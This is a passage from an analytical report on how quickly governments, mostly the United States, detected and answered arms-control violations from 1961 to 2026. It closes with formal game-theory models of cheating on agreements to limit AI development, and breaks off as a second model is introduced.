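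Engineering accounts for only part of those eight months. The commission had believed it could hold small atmospheric tests in Nevada within a few weeks, so Kennedy could have tested in the atmosphere, as the Soviets had, much sooner. But he was reluctant to spread fallout and had just offered to ban such tests.

Some parts of the programme took even longer. In June 1962 a missile carrying a warhead for a high-altitude test broke up a minute after launch and dropped debris on Johnston Island. In July another burned on its launch pad, contaminating it with plutonium. The July test succeeded only at its fourth attempt, on 26 October, and the series ended in early November, 14 months after the first Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union had been conducting a second atmospheric series since August.

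### What the Soviet Union gained

The first Soviet series consisted of 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (the equivalent of a million tons of TNT). It included the largest bomb ever exploded, with an estimated yield of 50 to 63 megatons. Khrushchev had told an American envoy in July that his scientists already had rockets for a 100-megaton bomb but still needed to test the bomb. The series ended before the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere.

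Under the timing test, the detection delay was practically zero. The response delay was two weeks if the underground test in Nevada counts as the response, or almost eight months if only atmospheric testing does. The Nevada test re-established that neither side would abstain from testing alone, but American designers could not learn as much about large weapons from it as from atmospheric tests. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had told Kennedy in August that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States by testing in the atmosphere while the Americans stayed underground.

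Even so, the slower response was probably quick enough. Panofsky's panel had thought that delaying any of the proposed American tests would not be critical, and the United States still had its existing arsenal throughout those eight months. As Schelling had expected, the size of the existing arsenals made the delay tolerable.

The calculation also changes if the violation began with the preparations. A series of 45 tests takes months to organise, and Kennedy concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. On that view, Washington had no usable evidence until the breakout was nearly complete. The moratorium covered only explosions, so a government could do most of the slow work without breaking any promise. Wohlstetter later found the same weakness in nuclear safeguards. In 1961 American officials made their own position worse by keeping their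 preparations secret, and therefore small.

### Paying to stay ready

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted protection against another surprise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they made their support conditional on four "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of other countries' explosions. These promises were key to winning the Senate's consent.

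Safeguard C, the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, came directly from the experience of 1961. The Air Force fitted out several NC-135 jets as flying laboratories, modified B-52 bombers to drop test devices, and kept aircraft that could sample a radioactive cloud. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico maintained the skills, and scientists who had worked on the 1962 series joined its exercises. Johnston Island remained available as a base. By 1968 the government had a list of tests that would begin two months after an order to resume and continue for about two years.

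To stay ready to test, the government had to fund a standing force of aircraft, islands, instruments and people every year, although it might never use them. In October 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department cut the funding and accepted a slower response. They ended the joint exercises, reduced contractor support by about half and stopped maintaining a stock of rockets for sampling clouds. They also planned to develop new instruments only as prototypes and to order the operational versions after a decision to test.

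Ogle died before writing a planned chapter on lessons, and four colleagues wrote an epilogue. They said the readiness programme had expired for practical purposes by 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from Safeguard C. Full readiness had lasted about six years and a reduced version about six more. The programme officially lasted longer, and in 1977 the Joint Chiefs reported that support for the safeguard had been adequate in the year to September 1976.

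The colleagues drew two lessons that apply beyond nuclear tests. First, a government preserves a capability more reliably by giving its people related and useful work than by storing equipment. The tunnels in Nevada had provided such work by accident before 1961, but the Pacific organisation had nothing similar to preserve it. Second, support for readiness fades as the danger seems to recede. Even senators who had championed the safeguards eventually turned to more pressing matters.

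They also believed that the moratorium had damaged American weapons in ways nobody noticed at the time. They argued that without a return to testing, much of the stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. All four had made careers in weapons testing and were arguing against a complete ban, which is a reason to discount their claim somewhat. But a government that has stopped an activity can easily overestimate how well it would perform if it resumed.

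### New START and the limits of a lawful response

The moratorium had no legal force, so Kennedy's response raised few legal questions. New START, by contrast, was a binding treaty that entered into force in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when missiles and launchers moved, and shared some telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight.

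*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces the treaty's gradual breakdown from March 2020, when the two governments paused inspections because of Covid-19. On 8 August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia promptly exempted all its facilities, claiming that American travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. The State Department formally found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023. On 21 February President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, although Russia said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits. The notifications under the treaty stopped a week later.

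*U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (US State Department, 2023) describes two steps in the American response. When Russia failed to provide its data on 30 March, the United States withheld its own. From 1 June it also stopped sending notifications about missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and declined to provide telemetry.

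In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally breach an obligation but is permitted because another state breached one first. Its purpose must be to bring that state back into compliance. It must be proportionate to the original breach and, in the American account, reversible. The United States told Russia in advance what it would do and offered to undo it if Russia returned to the treaty.

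These rules closely shaped Washington's response. The United States considered Putin's suspension legally invalid and the treaty still binding on both countries. It therefore kept to the warhead limit and withheld only the kinds of information and access that Russia was withholding. It also kept notifying Russia of missile launches and major exercises, as separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required. Loading extra warheads would have been hard to justify as a proportionate response to missing data, so a government that wanted to do so would have needed a different legal basis, such as leaving the treaty.

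In an agreement that relies on response in kind, the response can have two aims. If lawyers classify it as a countermeasure, its purpose is to restore the agreement, whereas the strategists of the 1960s wanted the victim to restore its own position. These aims coincide if a small matching step persuades the violator to comply again. Otherwise they conflict, because the victim has to keep its response small and easily reversible while the violator can use the time to its advantage.

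### What the countermeasures achieved

The measures did not bring Russia back. American and Russian officials met in late May 2023, just before the second set of measures, but Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to an American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia allowed no inspections and shared no data or telemetry in 2024.

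They also did not restore the United States' ability to check how many warheads sat on a missile, which inspectors could do and satellites cannot. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. That is plausible, since Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The department had high confidence that there was no large-scale activity above the limits, and it found no strategic imbalance that endangered the United States.

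Withholding American data could not give Washington any information about Russian warheads. This is the main difference from the test moratorium, where a country that resumes testing regains the knowledge it had given up. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended the measures as a way to deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it refused to obey. But they denied Russia little. It had not announced any plan to send inspectors since February 2020, so cancelling the visas removed an option it was not using, and the United States published its total numbers anyway in May 2023.

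The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank sceptical of arms control, questioned whether the United States had the ability and the will to answer violations in time. It argued that the country would be better off without arms control until it became more serious about enforcement. The dates partly support this complaint, since the United States revoked the visas almost ten months after Russia had refused an inspection. But a faster response of the same kind would have achieved no more. The United States was protected by the size of the forces it still had and by intelligence good enough to rule out a large Russian build-up. That intelligence would have weakened over time. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that without inspections and notifications, each side would gradually lose confidence that the other was observing the warhead limit.

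### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep its limits for another year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

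Those six months produced no replacement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, but that it was holding no dialogue with Moscow about one. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the presidents gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

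Either side could now respond to the other by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles, which is known as uploading. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* estimated how long this would take the United States. Adding warheads to land-based missiles would be complicated and probably take months. Submarines would have to return to port in rotation. The United States could load up to nearly 700 weapons onto its bombers very quickly.

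According to the same Federation of American Scientists analysis, the land-based force could carry 950 warheads, up from 400, and the submarines roughly 1,920. Bomber weapons bring the total to about 3,500. *Life after New START*, a post on the Russian Forces newsletter, gives a similar total. Comparing these totals with the old limit of 1,550 somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

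Russia has a similar option. A bipartisan commission set up by Congress found in 2023 that Russia had added substantial room for extra warheads to its missiles and had spare production capacity to support using it, according to Trachtenberg (2026) in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*. Trachtenberg favours uploading because it is the fastest way to strengthen the American force, and most alternatives would take years. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, agrees that both countries could double their deployed forces but thinks neither is ready for an unconstrained race.

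Both countries hold the extra warheads in reserve, which matters for the timing test. If Russia spent months loading its missiles and the United States noticed halfway through, the Americans could start loading theirs without first having to design or build anything. Detection is the weak point, because neither government now has to declare how many warheads it has deployed or admit an inspector who could check.

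### Why some responses were quick

The American responses in the two cases took anything from no time at all to almost ten months.

| What Moscow did | How the United States responded | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed nuclear tests, 1 September 1961 | Small underground test, 15 September 1961 | 2 weeks |
| Resumed nuclear tests, 1 September 1961 | Atmospheric series, from late April 1962 | Almost 8 months |
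| Failed to provide data, 30 March 2023 | Withheld its own data | None |
| Stopped notifications, 28 February 2023 | Stopped its own, 1 June 2023 | 3 months |
| Refused an inspection, August 2022 | Revoked inspectors' visas, 1 June 2023 | Almost 10 months |

The quickest responses relied on what was already in place. In 1961 Nevada had tunnels, finished devices and people who knew how to test them. In 2023 officials only had to withhold a file of treaty data. The atmospheric series was slow largely because the United States had disbanded the organisation needed to run it. A readiness programme like Safeguard C shortens this part of the response delay, but only while its funding continues.

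The quickest responses also involved simple decisions. Kennedy ordered underground tests four days after the first Soviet explosion. The evidence was beyond dispute, no ally had to agree, and a poll that July had found that Americans favoured resuming tests by more than two to one, even if the Soviet Union did not resume. Kennedy took months to decide on atmospheric tests, which raised harder questions about fallout and about his own proposal to ban them.

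The slower steps in 2023 needed hardly any engineering, and Washington did not need three months to stop sending notifications or ten to cancel a visa. It waited because it was still trying to persuade Russia to return to the treaty, and because its lawyers and diplomats wanted each step to be proportionate and easy to reverse. It could wait as long as it believed that Russia was not building up its forces on a large scale.

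## Radars, missiles and germ weapons: cases where the response came late or never

Moscow itself announced its departures of 1961 and 2023. When a government cheats in secret, or builds something in the open but denies that it breaks the rules, its rival must first work out what is happening and how sure it is of that conclusion. The United States responded to a Soviet radar in Siberia and a Russian cruise missile only years after each violation began. It never answered the Soviet biological weapons programme in kind. A nuclear test that Washington says China carried out in 2020 may prove similar.

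Four dates help locate the delay: when the violation began, when the United States suspected it, when it made an accusation and when it responded. Detection usually falls somewhere between the suspicion and the accusation, because a government rarely accuses a great power before it has evidence it is willing to use.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, a number they soon reduced to one, with 100 interceptor launchers. American officials reasoned that neither country would strike first if the other could still retaliate.

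The treaty's radar rules addressed the danger of breakout. A country could build interceptors and small radars in secret, store them and deploy them fairly quickly, but it would also need large radars to track incoming missiles. Soviet radars of this type took about five to seven years to build and were too big to hide from satellites, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. A large radar inland would be a sign that a nationwide defence might be coming, and because large radars were the slowest part to build, the other side would have years to respond.

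The United States had also wanted the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, or at least to be told about them. The Soviet Union refused both. The treaty did not restrict radars for tracking satellites, and Moscow later used that exemption as its excuse.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east. The Soviet leadership had reportedly decided to build it in 1979. Analysts thought work had started in 1981 or 1982, which meant the Americans had missed it for a year or more, although one of its two main buildings would be 150 metres long and 82 metres high. Koch and colleagues note that the intelligence agencies had no reason to prioritise searching that region.

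Even so, the warning came early. If the radar took five to seven years to build, the United States had roughly three to six years before the radar could work, and the Soviet Union would still have needed interceptors to go with it.

American diplomats raised the issue of the radar a few months later in the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later he dropped the qualification. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space. It was badly designed for that, since it faced the horizon and could not scan overhead. Even critics of Reagan's policy found the explanation unconvincing.

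Reagan did not ask the Defense Department for possible responses until June 1985, and he announced his choices in May 1986, almost three years after the radar was discovered. Most of them continued what the United States was already doing, including the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme he had launched four months before the discovery. He also stopped observing the limits in SALT II, a treaty the United States had followed but never ratified. He promised, however, not to deploy more strategic launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues found no response designed specifically for Krasnoyarsk.

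The United States used most of the time for diplomacy, partly because officials disagreed about how dangerous the radar was. Every agency thought it broke the treaty. Defense Department officials also believed the Soviet Union had chosen the site to help guide a nationwide missile defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar was poorly suited to that job. Former Soviet officials later said it was an early-warning radar, and that permafrost would have made it costly to build at Norilsk, a legal site in the far north. If they were right, the violation saved the Soviet Union money without bringing it much closer to a missile defence.

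The government of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. It later proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a "clear violation" of the treaty.

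Koch and colleagues credit persistent American pressure and Gorbachev's desire for better relations for Moscow's agreement to remove the radar. The pressure was less consistent than American statements suggested. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Washington did keep insisting that it would not conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and it relaxed that condition only after Moscow agreed to remove it.

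The prospect of discovery had not deterred the Soviet government. Russian commentators say it expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and to accept it as a technicality. The Americans objected more firmly than it had expected but, as it had foreseen, did not build a matching defence.

### Eleven years to answer a cruise missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections were unusually thorough, but they ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed the banned missiles.

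American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in about 2008. By the end of 2011 they had serious concerns, and in 2013 they raised them with Russia. The State Department made the accusation public in July 2014. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile of its own on 18 August, about eleven years after the first Russian tests.

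The way Russia tested the missile explains some of the delay in detecting the violation. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had exploited a treaty exception that let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test could look lawful on its own, so an observer had to know that both used the same missile to recognise the violation.

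Secrecy then made the evidence harder to use. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of companies involved, and presented its case again at a meeting of the treaty's commission in October 2016. But it did not publish the evidence, so the public had to take its word. Officials told Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, that they wanted to protect their sources and methods.

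Leaving the treaty also looked like a poor response at first. Thomas Moore, a former Senate arms control adviser, argued in War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* that ending the treaty would benefit only the country that already had a banned missile. Russia could have deployed its missile openly at once, while the United States had no equivalent.

That argument grows weaker the longer a government does nothing about the shortage. The treaty banned possessing and testing the missiles, but Washington believed it still allowed research. Yet it was not until the 2018 defence budget, more than three years after the public accusation, that Congress authorised $58 million for work on a mobile ground-launched missile. Ryan warned that even this work might break the treaty if it went as far as producing a missile. Still, the United States could have started paper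 designs in 2014 and shortened its eventual response time without giving up the chance that Russia would return to compliance.

The Trump administration cited China as well as Russia when the United States left the treaty. China had never joined and had built many missiles in the forbidden range. Treating the full eleven years as the time the United States took to answer Russia therefore overstates how directly the violation led to the response.

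The United States was able to carry out the August 2019 test only 16 days after the withdrawal because it used a Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile it already had. It fired the missile from a version of a ship's launcher that Russia had long complained about. The United States had installed such launchers at a missile defence base in Romania, and Russia said they could fire Tomahawks from land. The United States replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the necessary software.

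Fielding a missile force took much longer than testing a missile. The US Army made its first overseas deployment of the new Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk and SM-6 missiles, to the Philippines in April 2024. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Moscow announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own promise not to deploy such missiles.

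Russia gained a head start of more than seven years in fielding these missiles. The *New York Times* reported in February 2017 that Russia had two battalions, each with about four mobile launchers, and had moved one battalion to an operational base in December 2016. The advantage was limited because the United States and its allies could already strike the same region from ships and aircraft. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that the missiles gave Russia no advantage in Europe where they then stood. Russia fired missiles of this type at Ukraine in 2025, according to Ukraine's foreign minister.

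### Germ weapons that Washington did not want back

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three official sponsors and violated it from the start. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on germ weapons.

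In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military microbiology centre. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

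The official story survived for over a decade because people do catch anthrax from infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among the American scientists who found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that investigated in the city. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. That pattern fits a cloud of spores from the site, and bad meat would not have produced it.

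A leak at one site could not show how large the programme was, and neither could satellite images, because factories that grow bacteria for weapons look much like vaccine factories. The best evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. They said the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague and smallpox as well as anthrax.

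President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pressed Gorbachev about the programme in 1990, within a year of Pasechnik's defection. They did so privately, partly because they did not want to weaken a leader whose cooperation they needed. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992, but later visits broke down before inspectors reached the military's own laboratories. The State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

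The United States never resumed making biological weapons because, as Roberts explained, it saw little value in having them. Conclusive proof in 1979 would probably not have changed that, though it could have helped with medical defences. American spending on biological defence rose in the 1980s, but officials did not know the size of the programme they were preparing against.

The Soviet Union gained a weapon that its main rival lacked. The weapon probably would not have helped it in a war, because the United States could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Koch and colleagues list the Biological Weapons Convention among agreements that countries will inevitably violate but that may be worth having for the norms they set. That is a reasonable defence of the convention, but accepting it means giving up on the idea that verification will provide warning in time.

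### An alleged nuclear test in 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it.

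The United States already suspected China of testing before the alleged explosion in June 2020. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not call them violations. Another State Department report raised concerns about 2019 work at China's Lop Nur test site. TWZ, a defence news site, noted that this report came out in the same month as the alleged explosion.

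DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock passes into the rock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 70, while one in hard rock might reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion equivalent to 400 tons of TNT would then look like one of about 6 tons in salt, or 10 to 20 tons in hard rock. Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. However, Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because it is a salt lake.

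Either way, an explosion of that kind would be too small for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) to identify reliably. Its worldwide sensor network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. On the day of the accusation, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reported that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The two estimated locations are nearly 60 kilometres apart.

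Other researchers also failed to settle the question. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal whose features fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one part of the test site taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, which doesn't rule out a test in a tunnel or elsewhere on the very large site. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov 2026), a seismologist's reanalysis of that day, starts from three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the analysts missed it, or it never happened.

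The United States may know more than it has published. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's time and magnitude in February but would not tell NPR whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). No other government had confirmed the allegation by then, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute.

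China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. It has maintained that denial. In July, the China Daily opinion article *Holding the line* (2026) celebrated thirty years of China's testing moratorium.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Trump had announced in October 2025, before the accusation, that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Officials have not clearly explained what this means. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said soon afterwards that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Yeaw said in February that the policy did not mean huge explosions in the atmosphere but "presumes a response to a prior standard" set by China or Russia, according to Newsday. At a Senate hearing shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, Wright would not rule out an explosive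 test and said the decision belonged to the president, according to a report reposted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

The phrase implies a response in kind, but the evidence does not show what kind of test the United States would be matching. The National Academy study found that explosions below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. A test just large enough to start a chain reaction would teach designers less. Unless Washington can establish the size of the Chinese test, it cannot match the test or judge how much China gained.

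The United States also has little reason to want new nuclear tests. It has carried out more than 1,000 and China 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from a new round, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* argues. The directors of the American weapons laboratories had certified for 25 years in a row that there was no technical need to resume testing. Resuming tests might show resolve but help China more than the United States.

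By the autumn of 2026 Washington had chosen to improve its detection. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme, reports that the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to learn how to recognise decoupled nuclear explosions, the method it accuses China of using. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) also reports China's earlier denial.

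A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing CNN, reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, an idea that China had raised first. According to the Chinese outlet Guancha, the talks were informal and had touched on test sites, but Reuters could not confirm the report. Visits might reduce doubts about nuclear testing, but they would probably help more with future suspicions than with this one. Inspectors looking for a recent nuclear explosion rely partly on radioactive gases that decay within weeks or months, and any from June 2020 are long gone.

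### How doubt lengthens the delay

A government with weak evidence of cheating can act on it or wait for more. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. They then receive a signal that is five times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The chance rises to 36 per cent. A second independent signal of the same strength raises it to 74 per cent, and a third to 93 per cent. If the signals arrive six months apart and the government will act only when it is 90 per cent sure, it waits a year after the first signal. A government willing to act at 30 per cent could act after the first signal.

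Acting early makes sense when a mistaken response does little harm. A government that sees a 36 per cent chance of cheating could prepare a test site or pay for missile research, because it can stop if the suspicion proves wrong. Exploding a bomb or leaving a treaty on the same evidence could destroy an agreement that the other side was keeping. Much of the delay in the INF case came from treating withdrawal as the first serious step, when less drastic preparations could have come earlier.

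More time does not always bring more evidence. Photographs of Krasnoyarsk could show that the radar was getting taller, but not what its builders intended to do with it. In the INF case, the American government was confident long before it could make its evidence public. The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak remained in dispute until researchers could work in the city, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Old data can become more useful if scientists learn to read it better. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may explain why officials spoke about the 2020 event with so much more certainty in 2026.

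A violator can choose a form of cheating that has an innocent explanation. The ABM Treaty's silence on space-tracking radars and the INF Treaty's exception for fixed launchers both offered one. Rodgers and Bermudez find a similar weakness in the test ban, which does not define exactly where a permitted laboratory experiment ends and a nuclear explosion begins. Iklé predicted that democracies would hesitate after detecting a violation, but officials may also spend years deciding whether they have detected one.

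### The delays compared

| Case | Violation began | United States suspected | United States accused | Response in kind | Time from start to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | July 1983 | Late 1983 in private, January 1984 in public | None; broader military measures in May 1986 | About 4 to 5 years, to the broader measures |
| INF cruise missile | Tests from about 2008 | By late 2011 | 2013 in private, July 2014 in public | First comparable test, August 2019 | About 11 years |
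| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | After the 1979 outbreak | Questions in March 1980, formal finding in January 1984 | None | No response in kind |
| Alleged Chinese nuclear test | June 2020, if it happened | Date not public; wider concerns from 2019 | February 2026 | None by autumn 2026 | More than 6 years so far |

An average of these delays would mean little because there are only four cases, one is unproven, and two have no response date. The United States was the injured party in all four, so the table cannot show how quickly China or Russia would react to American cheating.

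The choice of cases also leaves out the best and worst results: governments that decided not to cheat because they feared a response, and governments that cheated without ever coming under suspicion. Koch and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their four historical cases, all of which involve violations, but add that arms control agreements nobody ever broke are rare.

The table also cannot show how fast a government would move if delay threatened its survival. The United States kept a large nuclear arsenal throughout, and in each case officials had reason to think they could safely wait. Their slowness is good evidence that governments take their time when they feel safe, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they believed they had only a few months.

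## What formal models say about warning time

No state has yet broken an agreement on AI chips, so there is no record of delays like the one for radars and missiles. Researchers have built formal models instead. They assign a number to each outcome, such as keeping an agreement, racing or falling behind, and calculate when a government that wants the highest number would cheat. The numbers are mostly assumptions, but the models are useful for showing which assumptions determine the answer. In one model, the time available for a response can shrink even while everybody keeps the agreement.

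### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie consider two powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the rival detects a violation, it drops its own restraint too, and the two race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both. Cheating does not pay if

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1**

The 1 on the right is the value of keeping the agreement. U(W) is the value of winning the race on the same scale, so a state with a U(W) of 2 values technological dominance twice as highly as continued cooperation. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through a war between them or loss of control over AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it breaks the agreement first. The left side is the average payoff a state can expect from cheating, with defeat and catastrophe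 both worth zero.

In their example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 after allowing for catastrophe, so cheating is worthwhile only if P(W|D) exceeds 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. They based the 0.1 partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They reasoned that a race without any coordination would be more dangerous than the survey estimate suggested.

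Time affects the model only through P(W|D), the cheat's chance of winning. If the rival discovers the cheating at once and responds, the two sides race from roughly equal positions and this chance is close to 0.5. It rises the longer the cheat works alone, because its lead grows. Aarne and Petrie give no formula for the increase. If, for illustration, each month of head start added 4 percentage points, the cheat's chance would reach 74 per cent after six months, so detection and response together would have to take less than six months to remove the incentive to cheat.

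That deadline depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56 and the rival has about six weeks. If U(W) is above 2.2, even immediate detection fails to deter cheating, because a 50 per cent chance of winning is worth more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might have a U(W) from 2 to 10. They chose 1.5 as a balance between that view and the view that states mostly want to keep what they have.

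At the other extreme, a race can be so dangerous that even a state certain to win would do better not to cheat. This happens when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third in the example. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), but that does not follow from their inequality.) Faster detection therefore changes the outcome only when the risk is moderate and winning is not too valuable.

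The model also treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5, a cheater would have less to fear and the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. In the illustration above, the rival would have less than three months instead of six.

A state makes a similar comparison when deciding whether to sign at all. With the example's numbers, a leading power that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race has an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement, so it would refuse to sign unless the other side offered concessions.

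### Why catch-up time falls during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single probability with a timeline. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that have both stopped making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Many of the numbers come from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040.

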